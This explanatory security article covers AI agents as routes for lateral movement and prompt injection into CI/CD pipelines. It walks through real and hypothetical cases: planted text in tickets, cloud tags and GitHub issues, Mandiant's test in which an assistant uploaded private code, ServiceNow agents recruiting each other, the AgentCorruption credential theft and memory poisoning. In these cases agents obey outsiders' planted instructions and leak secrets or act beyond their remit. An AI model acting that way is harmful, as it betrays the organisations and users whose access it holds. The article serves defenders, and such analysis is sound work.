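# AI agents as a route for lateral movement, and prompt injection into AI development pipelines

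## What are lateral movement, AI agents and AI development pipelines?

In lateral movement, an intruder moves from the first computer system they reach to others in the same organisation or connected to it. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions in other systems. Organisations give their agents logins to email, code, databases and cloud accounts, so an attacker who gains control of an agent can use it to move laterally into all of those systems. One way to gain control is prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions into the model's input and the model follows them. Software projects are exposed because many of them run agents that read bug reports and code from strangers and also have access to the project itself.

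### An ordinary intrusion

Attackers often land first on a machine that holds nothing they want. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, investigated an intrusion of this kind at a large federal agency in 2024, and AI doesn't appear in its account. On 11 July the intruders exploited a flaw in GeoServer, a program for publishing map data, on an internet-facing server. The flaw had been public for 11 days and let anyone run code on the server without logging in. From there the intruders scanned the internal network for web servers, file servers and machines that accept remote logins. They reached a web server and then a database server, mainly by brute-force password guessing. On 24 July they also broke into a second GeoServer through the same flaw, but they did so from outside the network, so this was a second break-in and not lateral movement.

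The agency took three weeks to notice the intrusion. Its security software had flagged one of the intruders' tools on the first GeoServer on 15 July, but nobody saw the alert, and the web server had no such software. The agency began investigating only on 31 July, after an alert from the database server.

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists many ways of making such a move, and most follow one of two routes. The first is over network connections, where the attacker exploits a flaw in a service listening on the next machine or takes over a remote session that a user already has open. The second is through stolen identities, where the attacker logs in to the next system with something it accepts as proof that he is someone else. This can be a password, a stored password hash, a Kerberos ticket (a proof of login common on corporate networks), a browser's session cookie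 or an access token, which is a string that lets whoever holds it act as a given user or program. A stolen cookie gets past some multi-factor logins because the real user has already completed the login. In practice the routes overlap. The intruders at the federal agency needed network scans to find their next targets and passwords to get into them.

One of the catalogue's lesser-known entries is "taint shared content", in which an attacker plants malicious code in a network drive or an internal code repository and waits for someone on another machine to open it. Indirect prompt injection works in much the same way, except that the attacker plants plain text and a model reads it.

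### How an agent works, and why text can steer it

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cybersecurity agencies of the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes an agent as a language model together with external tools, external data, memory and some way of planning. An ordinary program connects these parts. It combines the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents the task needs into a text called the context, which it passes to the model. The model responds with text that may include a request to use a tool, such as to open a file or send a message. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final answer. Some tools come with the agent, while others come from an MCP server, a program that offers tools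 or data to agents through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol.

The surrounding program or the MCP server can hold the credentials. The model can then send an email from somebody's account just by producing the right request, without seeing a password.

The way a language model handles its context creates a weakness that ordinary software mostly lacks. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains it by comparison with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and a badly written program pastes them into a command of its own. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database engine can never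 run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and documents as one sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text that models work with, and predicts the next token from all of them together. In David C's example, the model's context contains both an instruction from a recruiter's system to score a CV against the job's requirements and a line the candidate has hidden in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

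Not every injection works. Developers can mark outside text as data and train models to give the operator's instructions priority. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on AI agents in software pipelines, describes the leading models as increasingly resistant to instructions placed in the description of a code change. But these measures don't stop every injection, and an attacker who can submit text for free can keep trying. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix, and recommends that designers think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". "Confused deputy" is an older security term for a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, but he thinks they can only limit what a model is able to do.

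*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types the instructions into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions into content that the application will later read, such as a web page, an email or a bug report, and the user is the victim. The indirect form scales better because one poisoned page can affect every user whose application retrieves it.

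The indirect form matters more for lateral movement because it lets an outsider use someone else's access. The direct form can also do harm. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. An employee from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which the employee could not have done himself.

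Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, though people often confuse them. Jailbreaking means getting a model to do something its makers trained it to refuse. An injection may not need a jailbreak. If the planted instructions are for a routine task, such as reading a file or posting a comment, the model may have no reason to refuse.

### From a submitted change to a published package

A CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline is a set of automated jobs that test, build and publish software when someone submits code or comments. Much open-source software is hosted on GitHub, whose pipeline service is called GitHub Actions.

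Suppose a stranger wants to fix a bug in a public project. He copies the project, edits the code and opens a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge his change. GitHub treats the opening of a pull request as an event, which can start a workflow, a series of jobs that the maintainers have defined in a file in the repository. Each job runs on a temporary machine called a runner, which on GitHub's hosted service is a fresh virtual machine. The runner downloads the code, including the stranger's changes, and tests it. If the maintainers are satisfied, they merge the change.

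Later, a release job builds the package and uploads it to a public registry such as npm, the main registry for JavaScript. The job has to prove that the upload comes from the project, so it may hold a publish token. Users then install the new version. If the package contains a post-install script, which is code that runs automatically on installation, it runs on their machines. A software supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a package, extension or tool they trust. Pipelines attract attackers because whoever holds the publish token of a popular package can reach everyone who updates it.

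AI agents sit near the public-facing start of this path. A reviewer agent starts when someone opens a pull request. It reads the title, description and changed code, then posts comments. A triage agent starts when someone opens an issue, which is a bug report or a request, and may sort, label or answer it. Unless the maintainers require approval for each run, a stranger can start either agent by submitting a pull request or an issue. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all ship ready-made versions. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues searched code on GitHub and found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's version and 1,600 that refer to Google's. These file counts show that the practice is common, but not how many projects let strangers start an agent without approval.

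An agent on a runner has several credentials within reach:

- The GITHUB_TOKEN is an access token that GitHub creates afresh for each job. It works only in the repository that contains the workflow, and it expires when the job ends, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. With write access, it lets its holder change things in that repository.
- The agent may also need a key for the model provider's service, which costs the owner money if someone else uses it.
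- Some workflows expose more than that. Aikido, a security company, lists cloud access tokens among the secrets that put a workflow at risk when an AI agent can reach them.

The publish token belongs in the release job, which no outsider should be able to start. So whether an attacker can get from a bug report to a published package depends a good deal on how well a project separates its early jobs from its late ones.

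Coding agents also load an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, and treat it as guidance from the project's owner. But the file is part of the code, so a stranger can add or change it in a pull request.

### Four cases that look alike

News stories about attacks involving AI cover at least four different things.

| Case | What the attacker does | Whose AI acts | Who uses the credentials |
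| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hijacked agent | Plants instructions in content that the agent reads | The victim's | The agent, over its normal connections |
| Stolen agent credentials | Copies the agent's tokens or keys and logs in with them | Nobody's, necessarily | The attacker, possibly from his own machine |
| Installed agent run by malware | Gets code onto a computer, which starts an agent already there and gives it a task | The victim's | The agent, with the computer user's access |
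| Attacker's own AI | Uses a model to write malware, find flaws or plan the attack | The attacker's | The attacker, if he obtains any |

In *AI agents as attack pivots*, Schneider (2026), a security consultant, uses the term "agent-mediated lateral movement" for attacks in which a hijacked agent acts on the next system with its own legitimate access. He considers the objection that this is still the old identity route, because the attacker is abusing the agent's identity. He replies that the attacker never touches the credentials. That seems right, and it means that replacing a token, which locks out someone who stole it, doesn't stop an attacker who never had it and whose planted text is still where the agent will read it.

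Stolen credentials are the older problem. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal agents' keys and tokens when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them badly. This is the identity route that MITRE ATT&CK already describes, except that the stolen credentials belong to an agent.

Malware already running on a machine can start an installed AI agent and give it requests just as the user would, so the attacker doesn't need to hide instructions in a document for the agent to read. The malicious packages in the 2025 Nx attack used developers' own AI tools this way.

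These three cases belong together because the attacker exploits the victim's own agent or the access its owner gave it. Attacks that use the attacker's own AI are different. A phishing email written by a model, for example, works equally well against a company that has never installed an agent, so restricting agents would not stop it.

Reports mix the cases partly because a single attack can involve more than one of them. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code Action could strip secrets from the environment of the shell commands it ran, but did not protect its file-reading tool in the same way. That tool could open a system file containing the workflow's key for Anthropic's models and potentially other credentials. An attack that used this gap would first hijack the agent and then use it to steal credentials.

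The other reason is that investigators often see only the end of an attack. Schneider's article opens by stating that someone used a publicly disclosed injection method against Cline, a coding assistant, to steal a token, then used the token to publish an unauthorised version. He later writes that the public advisory does not establish whether the attacker went through each step of that method, though he thinks it very likely. The hijacking of the agent is therefore an inference, although the theft of the token is on record. The same problem affects totals, so anyone quoting CrowdStrike's figures on attacks and AI needs to know which of the four cases they count.

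### Prompt injection and ordinary software flaws

AI products can also have ordinary software bugs. Schneider mentions one in mcp-atlassian, an MCP server that connects agents to the workplace tools Confluence and Jira. A flaw in how it handled web requests let an attacker steal the server's cloud credentials without logging in. The attack didn't require a model or misleading text. Brodt and colleagues' account of prompt-based attacks excludes conventional exploits, such as memory corruption in an application that contains a model, even when they cause the same damage.

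A simple test is whether the attack would still work if no model read the attacker's text. The mcp-atlassian attack would, but the one using a CV with a hidden line would not.

Some attacks combine an ordinary software bug with prompt injection. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* describes a flaw that let an attacker use a fake bot account to get past the action's permission check. The attacker's issue then contained instructions, disguised as an error message, that led the agent to copy credentials from the runner into the issue, where the attacker could collect them. Anthropic patched the vulnerability within four days of learning about it, and version 2.1.128 of Claude Code closed the file-reading gap that Microsoft had reported. Such patches remove an entry point or the agent's access to a secret, but the model still processes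 a stranger's text and its owner's instructions as one sequence.

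## How can an agent carry an attacker from one system to another?

An attacker can reach a second system through a hijacked agent if the agent reads text that outsiders can write and has permission to act on a system that they can't. The attacker doesn't need an account on the second system or a network route to it, because the agent already has both.

### From a text field to a second system

Suppose a software company has an agent answer its public ticket queue. The agent reads each new ticket, looks up the code involved, fixes small bugs and replies to the customer. An attack on it would take four steps:

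1. The attacker submits a ticket that looks like a bug report and includes instructions meant for the agent. He doesn't have to break into anything, because the queue exists to take text from strangers.
2. The agent starts work on the ticket. The program around the model copies the text into the context next to the company's own instructions, as it does with every ticket.
3. The model's plan changes. It would have searched the code for an error message, but now it produces a request to open a file of passwords.
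4. The program carries out the request with the agent's own login. The second system checks that the login is valid and that the account may read the file, then returns the contents.

The last step is the confused deputy problem. The second system can check which account sent a request, but not who originated it. The company's logs will show an agent reading a file it had permission to read.

Some developers have the agent settle its whole plan before it reads any outside text, so that a ticket can't add a new tool to the plan. Brodt and colleagues point out that the text can still affect the details of the planned actions. For example, an agent that already planned to send an email might send it to an address the attacker chose. They also describe planted text that gets round a fixed plan by telling the agent to act when the user next says something ordinary, such as "thanks", because by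 then the agent is making a new plan.

An attacker can use almost any field as the entry point. Schneider lists issue titles, email bodies, order comments, file metadata and Slack messages. People created these fields for communication or record-keeping and had little reason to guard them as they would a login form. He calls an agent in this position a "trust bridge" because it connects a place where anyone can write to a system that was never meant to accept instructions from there. He argues that agents make unusually good bridges because they have tools in many systems, act without a person approving each crossing, and take instructions in ordinary language. How much they can do without approval varies a good deal in practice. If an agent has to ask before each important action, the attacker must also get the request past whoever approves it.

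### The same systems with and without the agent

The diagram shows reachability in an example company that has a public ticket queue, a private code repository and a secrets store, which is a service that keeps passwords and access tokens for other programs. An arrow means that the person or thing at its start can affect the one it points to.

```
Without the agent

  outsider --> ticket queue

With the agent

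  outsider --> ticket queue --> agent --> code repository
                                  |
                                  +-----> secrets store
                                  |
                                  +-----> public replies --> outsider
```

Without the agent, the outsider can only write tickets and read the replies. To do more, the outsider would have to write a ticket that persuades an employee to do something foolish. The company then gives the agent read access to the ticket queue, write access to the repository and read access to the secrets store. The outsider can now reach both private systems through the agent, although the company only added one account to each. An administrator checking the repository's access list would see a legitimate account for an internal tool, but would not see that the tool takes text from the public.

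An agent that reads from *r* places where outsiders can write, and can act on *w* systems they can't otherwise reach, creates *r* × *w* new paths of this kind. In the example, that is 1 × 2 = 2. An office assistant that reads email, tickets and shared documents and can act on five internal systems creates 15, and letting it act on a sixth adds three more. A company that approves these connections one at a time may never consider the total.

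The arrow back to the outsider shows how stolen data gets out. Brodt and colleagues cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the three conditions for stealing data through a model: it reads untrusted text, it can reach sensitive data, and it can send information outside. The agent in the example meets all three. If the company stopped it from posting public replies, the attacker would need another way to get the secrets out, but he could still use the agent to damage the code, because sabotage doesn't require sending anything back to him.

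### How small chances add up

These arrows show what a hijacked agent could do, and most injections fail. An attacker who can submit tickets for free can keep trying, though. If each attempt works with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 2% and *n* = 100, the attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, and the chance first exceeds 50% at the 35th attempt. These figures are illustrative and don't describe any particular product.

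| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Making the agent twenty times harder to fool cuts the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts from 87% to 10%. With 1,000 attempts, his chance is above 50% again.

Here *p* has to be the chance that the whole attack works, which is lower than the chance that the model accepts the planted instruction. If a model accepts the instruction 20% of the time and then completes the action on the second system in 10% of those cases, *p* is 2%.

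The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. If 2% of companies run an agent that always obeys a certain piece of text, and the other 98% run one that never does, a single attempt on a randomly chosen company has a 2% chance of working. A hundred attempts on that company with the same text still have a 2% chance of getting in, because if the first fails, the rest will too. The attacker reaches 87% only by trying a hundred different companies, and then he can't choose which one he breaks into.

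Real agents fall somewhere in between. A model's output can vary from one run to the next, so a text that failed once may work later, but it is more likely to fail again than it would be if the attempts were independent. The attacker can rewrite his text after each failure, which may raise *p*. But each of a hundred unusual tickets in a public queue gives the company another chance to notice him.

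### The seven stages of promptware

Getting into the second system is usually only part of an attack. Brodt and colleagues use the word "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware, and they divide a promptware attack into seven stages. They adapt the idea from the "kill chain", a model that security analysts use to break conventional intrusions into steps. Here are the stages, applied to the ticket queue:

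| Stage | What happens | In the ticket-queue example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial access | Planted text enters the model's context | The agent reads the ticket |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model to do something that its training or its operator forbids | The ticket presents a forbidden request as approved maintenance |
| Reconnaissance | The model finds out which tools and data it can reach | The agent lists the repositories it can open |
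| Persistence | The planted text survives into later sessions | The ticket stays open, or the agent saves the text to its memory |
| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | The agent keeps returning to a web page that the attacker edits |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, users, applications or systems | The agent changes code in the repository |
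| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what he wanted | A password appears in a public reply |

Reconnaissance comes later in a promptware attack than in a conventional intrusion, where attackers study the target before they break in. A promptware attacker may not know which application will read the injected text, so the text can instruct the model to explore the system it has reached. An attacker who wrote the text for a specific product can skip this stage.

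Most of the other stages, including the jailbreak, are optional too. The only strict dependency between stages is that command and control requires persistence, because an agent that loses the planted text when the session ends won't fetch more instructions. The agent must also be able to fetch material from the internet. In an October 2024 demonstration, researchers stored instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it collect new commands from GitHub issues.

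An attacker's text can persist in an old email or document, but it has no effect until the application retrieves it, so the attacker depends on someone asking a related question. Text in the assistant's long-term memory is a stronger form of persistence because it enters every later conversation, whatever the user asks about.

Brodt and colleagues divide lateral movement by whether it leaves the device. On the device, one agent inside an application can trigger another, or a hijacked agent can use the application's permissions to start other programs. Their example is an attack on Google Assistant in which a calendar invitation led to covert surveillance through Zoom. Beyond the device, injected text can travel between users whose assistants exchange messages, or one application can store poisoned data that another application's model later reads. They describe this as a shift from 1:1 to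 1:n, in which one successful injection can compromise several systems.

Two of the surveyed attacks, both from August 2025, closely resemble the ticket-queue example. In one, instructions in a Jira ticket led Cursor, an AI code editor, to leak credentials. In the other, a GitHub issue led Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to leak data from the user's Gmail account. The Comet case is a pure example of agent-mediated lateral movement, because an issue tracker has no access to anyone's email, but the browser's agent had access to both the issue and the Gmail account.

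The model's categories are looser than the word "malware" might suggest. It counts opening Zoom on a phone that the attacker's text has already reached as lateral movement, though network defenders normally use that term for movement between systems. Persistence is looser still, since a malicious ticket qualifies just by remaining in the ticket system. A long chain in this model is therefore not always a sophisticated attack. None of the chains in the survey went through more than five stages. Brodt and colleagues offer the model as a way of thinking and say that attackers may skip or merge stages.

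### Orca's cloud tags

Orca Security, which sells a cloud security platform, tested the early steps using tags, the short labels that usually record which team is responsible for each virtual machine. Few people would think of tags as an input. In Orca's scenario, attackers have taken over a small internet-facing service that a company uses to work out its cloud costs. They fail to move through the network, and the service's account gives them almost nothing of value, but it can edit tags. They write instructions into a tag and wait for a security engineer's AI assistant to read it.

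For the test, Orca installed Prowler, an open-source program that checks cloud accounts for security problems and includes an assistant, Lighthouse AI, that answers questions about the findings. Orca gave the installation read access to virtual machines in a demonstration account, tagged one of the machines, ran a scan and then queried the assistant. The first tag contained an instruction to talk like a pirate, a common and harmless way of checking whether a model follows injected text, and Orca counts this test as a success. Orca wrote further tags intended to make the assistant list its tools and run one. Schneider, discussing the same demonstration, says the assistant did invoke tools beyond its intended scope.

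Even by Schneider's description, Orca never reached a second system. The assistant could read a demonstration cloud account and answer the person using it. Orca says that making an agent print things on a screen isn't frightening, and that the danger starts when it can send email, change code or make payments. The test is good evidence that a cloud tag can steer an agent, but it doesn't show whether the same tag could get an agent with write access to alter a company's cloud account. That would depend on the model and on what its tools allowed.

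Schneider also says that traditional security controls "saw nothing" during the demonstrations. That may well be true, but nobody stole or changed anything in Orca's account, so the controls had little to detect.

In Orca's scenario, an attacker who can edit a company's cloud tags has already broken in, and the agent helps him get further. With a public ticket queue, the same text gets an attacker in and carries him to other systems. Orca's "attack hypothesis" for Open Mercato, an open-source framework for business software, is similar to the queue. An outsider places an order on a website and hides instructions in the comment field, and an employee later asks the AI assistant to summarise recent orders.

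It also points out that an attacker can profit without hijacking the agent. A tag can contain a link disguised as documentation. The assistant passes the link on as genuine, which makes it convincing, and the engineer who clicks it does the damage with his own access.

### Mandiant's repository test

*AI risk and resilience* (September 2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response and security-testing business, warns that one poisoned data source can turn a trusted agent into a "conduit" for lateral movement. In a test from the same report, Mandiant got an agent to move private code out of a company, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

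Mandiant's testers targeted an internal AI assistant that managed a company's code repositories and CI/CD pipelines. They persuaded it that it was taking part in an authorised security test, then gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. The assistant copied sensitive internal repositories and uploaded them to the testers' account. The company's controls allowed the transfer because GitHub was on the list of approved sites.

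The testers gave the assistant one of their own tokens instead of stealing one from it, which is almost the reverse of credential theft. The assistant read the private code with the access the company had given it and used the testers' token only to deliver the copies. The company could have replaced every password it owned without affecting that token, which belonged to somebody else's account.

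The list of approved sites failed for a related reason. A developer's assistant needs to reach GitHub, where the company may keep its own code, but outsiders have accounts there too. To stop the transfer, the company would have had to check the destination account as well as the site.

Help Net Security doesn't say how the testers reached the assistant. If they typed to it as employees would, they already had a foothold and used direct prompt injection. If they planted the text in a ticket or a document, an outsider might have been able to do the same. A remark by Jurgen Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting arm, makes the first more likely, though he may not have had this engagement in mind. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns*, from April 2026, he says that in several engagements the testers first tricked their way in and then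 had the company's authorised AI do the rest, including stealing data and changing policies. If the testers did type to the assistant, the test shows what an intruder with a small foothold can do, which is lateral movement in the ordinary sense. It is weaker evidence of what an outsider with no foothold can do.

Mandiant's testers also combined an ordinary software flaw with a planted prompt. The March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes an application that let them write into another person's profile by changing the user ID in a request. They left a prompt there, and from then on, whenever that person logged in, the agent emailed the testers his private data. In a different test, they exploited a flaw in one of an agent's tools and recovered the key the agent used to look up service tickets. Having the key meant they didn't have to rely on the agent to keep acting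 for them, as they did in the profile test.

### Is this identity theft under a new name?

Schneider argues that agents differ from the overpowered service accounts that companies have worried about for years, because the attacker never touches the agent's credentials.

The sceptic's case is stronger than this reply suggests. The confused deputy is an old idea in computer security, and MITRE's catalogue of techniques already includes taking over a remote session that a user has left open, which an attacker can do without learning the password. So never holding the credential doesn't, by itself, justify Schneider's claim to have found a third class of movement alongside network and identity. The agent's permissions also limit the damage in the same way whether the attacker steals its token or misleads its model. For example, if the agent can't open the secrets store, neither attack can use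 it to steal the secrets.

The distinction does matter in practice, because making the credential impossible to copy would stop only one of the two attacks. If the company kept the agent's token in hardware that used it on the agent's behalf and never released it, an attacker could not steal the token but could still carry out the attack by writing a ticket.

Such hardware would have stopped the Salesloft Drift thefts of 2025. Salesloft makes sales software, and Drift is its AI chat agent. Customers connected Drift to their other systems, especially Salesforce, where companies keep records of their customers. These connections used OAuth, a standard that lets one application act inside another with a token instead of the user's password.

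According to Salesloft's statement, which SecurityWeek quotes, intruders had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows. They then got into Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens for customers' connections. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account.

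The intruders stole data from Salesforce from 8 August, or possibly earlier, until at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's threat intelligence staff (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They queried customers' accounts, support cases, users and sales opportunities, exported large volumes of data, and then searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Larsen and colleagues believe that stealing these credentials was the main purpose. On 9 August the intruders also used tokens from Drift's email connection to get into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations the campaign might have affected.

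Google's account describes no prompt injection, and Salesloft said that a weakness in Drift was not the cause. The intruders could have done the same with any product that stored its customers' tokens in one place. The case comes up in discussions of AI security because Drift is an AI agent, but the thefts did not depend on a model misreading anything. They were also far larger than Orca's or Mandiant's tests, so counting them as an agent-mediated attack greatly overstates what such attacks have done so far.

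After the thefts, Larsen and colleagues could publish the internet addresses the intruders had connected from, many of them exit points of the anonymity network Tor, and the names of the software they had used. Customers could search their logs for these. But a hijacked agent would send requests from its usual address, using its usual software, so such a search would find nothing odd.

Salesloft and Salesforce cut off the intruders' access through Drift on 20 August by revoking all its active tokens. Some customers remained at risk because the stolen data could contain passwords and keys to other systems. Google advised them to find and replace those credentials.

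An attacker can also switch methods partway through an attack. In one intrusion that Mandiant investigated, the attacker hijacked a developer's AI coding session and went on to steal GitHub tokens. The attack on the coding assistant Cline may have followed a similar course. Once attackers have a token, they can log in from their own machines without the agent. Investigators who trace the strange login will easily find the stolen token, but they may have to go back through everything the agent had read to learn how it was stolen.

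## How does a compromise spread from one agent to the next?

An attacker who controls one agent can reach others by having it send them messages, write to memory they read, or leak cloud credentials that give access to them. The attacker has to mislead a second model when using messages or memory, but may not need to with cloud credentials, which let him read the other agents' code and data himself.

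### How one ServiceNow agent recruited another

Companies use ServiceNow to handle IT tickets and other internal requests. Its AI product, Now Assist, lets an agent that can't finish a task find another agent that can. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that AppOmni, which sells security for this kind of business software, had shown in a test on the real product that the feature could be used against its users.

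Aaron Costello, who led AppOmni's security research at the time, set up two of the ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One summarised incident tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He also created a user who could submit tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. He then filed a ticket as that user. In its description, he instructed any agent reading it to copy in the text of a second, private ticket before doing its own job, and added that the agent could ask other agents for help.

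The ticket had no effect until the administrator had the first agent work on it. Now Assist then brought in the record-management agent, which read the private ticket and copied its text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection, because the planted text reaches one agent and that agent gets others to carry out the instructions in it. In further tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role and, where email was set up, to send data out of the company.

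By default, Now Assist's agents run with the privileges of whoever started the conversation, so both agents had the administrator's access. The second agent contributed a tool for changing records. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes the attack as low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones, which isn't quite accurate, because the low privileges belonged to the user who wrote the ticket. If a junior employee with no access to the private ticket had started the first agent, the copying should have failed, however many agents were involved.

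Several default settings made the recruitment possible. Both of the language models that customers could choose supported it. Agents deployed to the same chat channel automatically joined one team, and each became visible to the others once published. According to Costello, ServiceNow's security staff confirmed that all this was intended and updated the documentation. He found the recruitment alarming because it was "expected behavior" under certain default options, as The Hacker News quotes him.

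The default settings alone don't make the attack possible, though. The agents' tools must also run without a person approving each action, and a setting that forces all of an agent's tools to run that way is off by default. So not every Now Assist customer was necessarily exposed. AppOmni also had a commercial interest in the finding, since it announced a monitoring tool for Now Assist agents on 19 November (AppOmni, 2025). But ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour, so there is little reason to doubt the test.

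### When a message hides its origin

ServiceNow's agents passed on a stranger's request, but an agent can also turn a stranger's text into what looks like the agent's own opinion. Tenet Security demonstrated this in August 2026 using Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software.

Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes an attack in which the attacker sends Sentry a fake error report containing a fake fix. Sentry's AI, Seer, reads the report and presents the fix as its own conclusion. A developer's coding agent trusts Seer and runs the attacker's code.

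A coding agent might treat a command in a stranger's bug report with caution, but this command arrives as a diagnosis from a service the developer chose to use. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-agent system security, says that security depends partly on whether information about identity, origin and authorisation survives when text passes between agents. Here the origin was lost when Seer restated the report. Signing Seer's messages would not have helped, because the diagnosis did come from Seer.

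Tenet reports that its technique worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code when the agent read planted entries in Cloudflare's firewall logs. The attack through Seer is a different version, and that figure doesn't show how often it succeeds.

### AgentCorruption and the shared role

On 8 October 2026, Zenity Labs, a group of security researchers, published an attack on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the platform that Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers for running AI agents. Zenity named it AgentCorruption. The researchers tested it on the live service with an agent they had built themselves. Cornelißen (2026), in *AgentCorruption*, gives the steps:

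1. The researchers gave a simple agent a standard tool for making web requests and chatted with it as any member of the public might.
2. Each AgentCore agent runs in its own small virtual machine. Programs on that machine can get temporary AWS credentials from a metadata service, which answers at an internal address. The researchers asked the agent to fetch the credentials and send them to a server they controlled, and it did.
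3. The credentials also worked outside AgentCore, so the researchers could use them from their own computer and no longer needed the agent.
4. The credentials carried the permissions of the agent's execution role, which is the AWS identity that determines what the agent may do. The default role covered every AgentCore resource in the same account and region, although this agent had no need of the others.

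With that role, the researchers could list the other agents and download their software, including the source code. They could call internal agents that weren't meant to be public, read users' private conversations, change the agents' memories and retrieve stored keys for outside services. The separate virtual machines didn't prevent this, because the role gave access to the other agents through AWS's ordinary interfaces.

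The attack begins as direct prompt injection, with the attacker as the user, and becomes credential theft once the credentials leave the platform. Making the other agents' models harder to mislead would not have protected their source code or conversations after that point.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 20 agents open to the public, and each has a 5% chance of leaking its credentials in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one leaks them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, whether or not the agents share a role. If each role covers only its own agent, an average of one agent is exposed each year. If every role covers all 20, the average rises to nearly 13, and the company has to worry about its weakest agent because a single leak exposes them all.

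Zenity reported the credential leak to AWS on 25 December 2025 and the broad role on 12 January 2026. AWS dealt with them at different times. On 14 February it addressed the leak by switching AgentCore to a newer version of the metadata service, which requires a program to get a session token before it requests credentials. This blocks tools that can only fetch a web address. An agent that can run shell commands could still make both requests, and Cornelißen describes the first step of the attack as harder since February but still possible.

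AWS took longer to restrict the role's permissions. It told Zenity in February that it was working on the cause, but closed the first report in April as "informative". When Zenity checked on 22 June, the role's permissions had not changed. By 29 September, the role could no longer call other agents, read private conversations or retrieve secrets from AWS's secrets store, and AWS had narrowed other permissions. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* says the excessive permissions lasted until at least September, but Zenity knows only that AWS made the change between its two checks.

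AWS does not accept that this was a vulnerability, and a spokesperson quoted by Cornelißen called it "expected and documented behavior". AWS has a point, because the metadata service exists to give credentials to software on the machine, and customers could have written a narrower role. But a customer who accepts a default may not know how much it allows, and AWS did eventually narrow this one. Zenity was not alone in objecting to it. *AgentCore or AgentSore* (Torkura, 2026) had shown on 22 June how an attacker could exploit an over-broad role that came with AgentCore's starter toolkit. If AWS changed only the default for new roles, agents that customers deployed earlier may still have the old permissions.

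The damage from a different attack on AgentCore also depended on what the role allowed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes two ordinary software flaws that the security company BeyondTrust found in the platform's Python toolkit. A specially written package name could make the toolkit run an attacker's command inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. The command could then read the credentials of any role that the customer had attached. The isolation around the sandbox held in BeyondTrust's tests. AWS fixed the first flaw, BeyondTrust found a way round the fix, and AWS fixed the second flaw in version 1.18.1.

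According to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*, AWS announced at its re:Invent 2026 conference that it would give every agent and sub-agent its own identity. This limits the damage from a compromised agent only if each identity has narrow permissions.

### False records in memory

Many agents save notes for later sessions. When a new request arrives, the program around the model adds the relevant notes to the context. A false note can then affect a user who has done nothing unusual and may never have dealt with the attacker who planted it. Planting such a note is called memory poisoning.

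The false note can be an instruction or a false fact. Suppose an attacker gets a purchasing assistant to record that a supplier has changed its bank account. Weeks later, an employee asks the assistant to prepare a payment to that supplier, and it fills in the attacker's account number. A filter that looks for commands in the memory would probably miss the note because it looks like any other business record.

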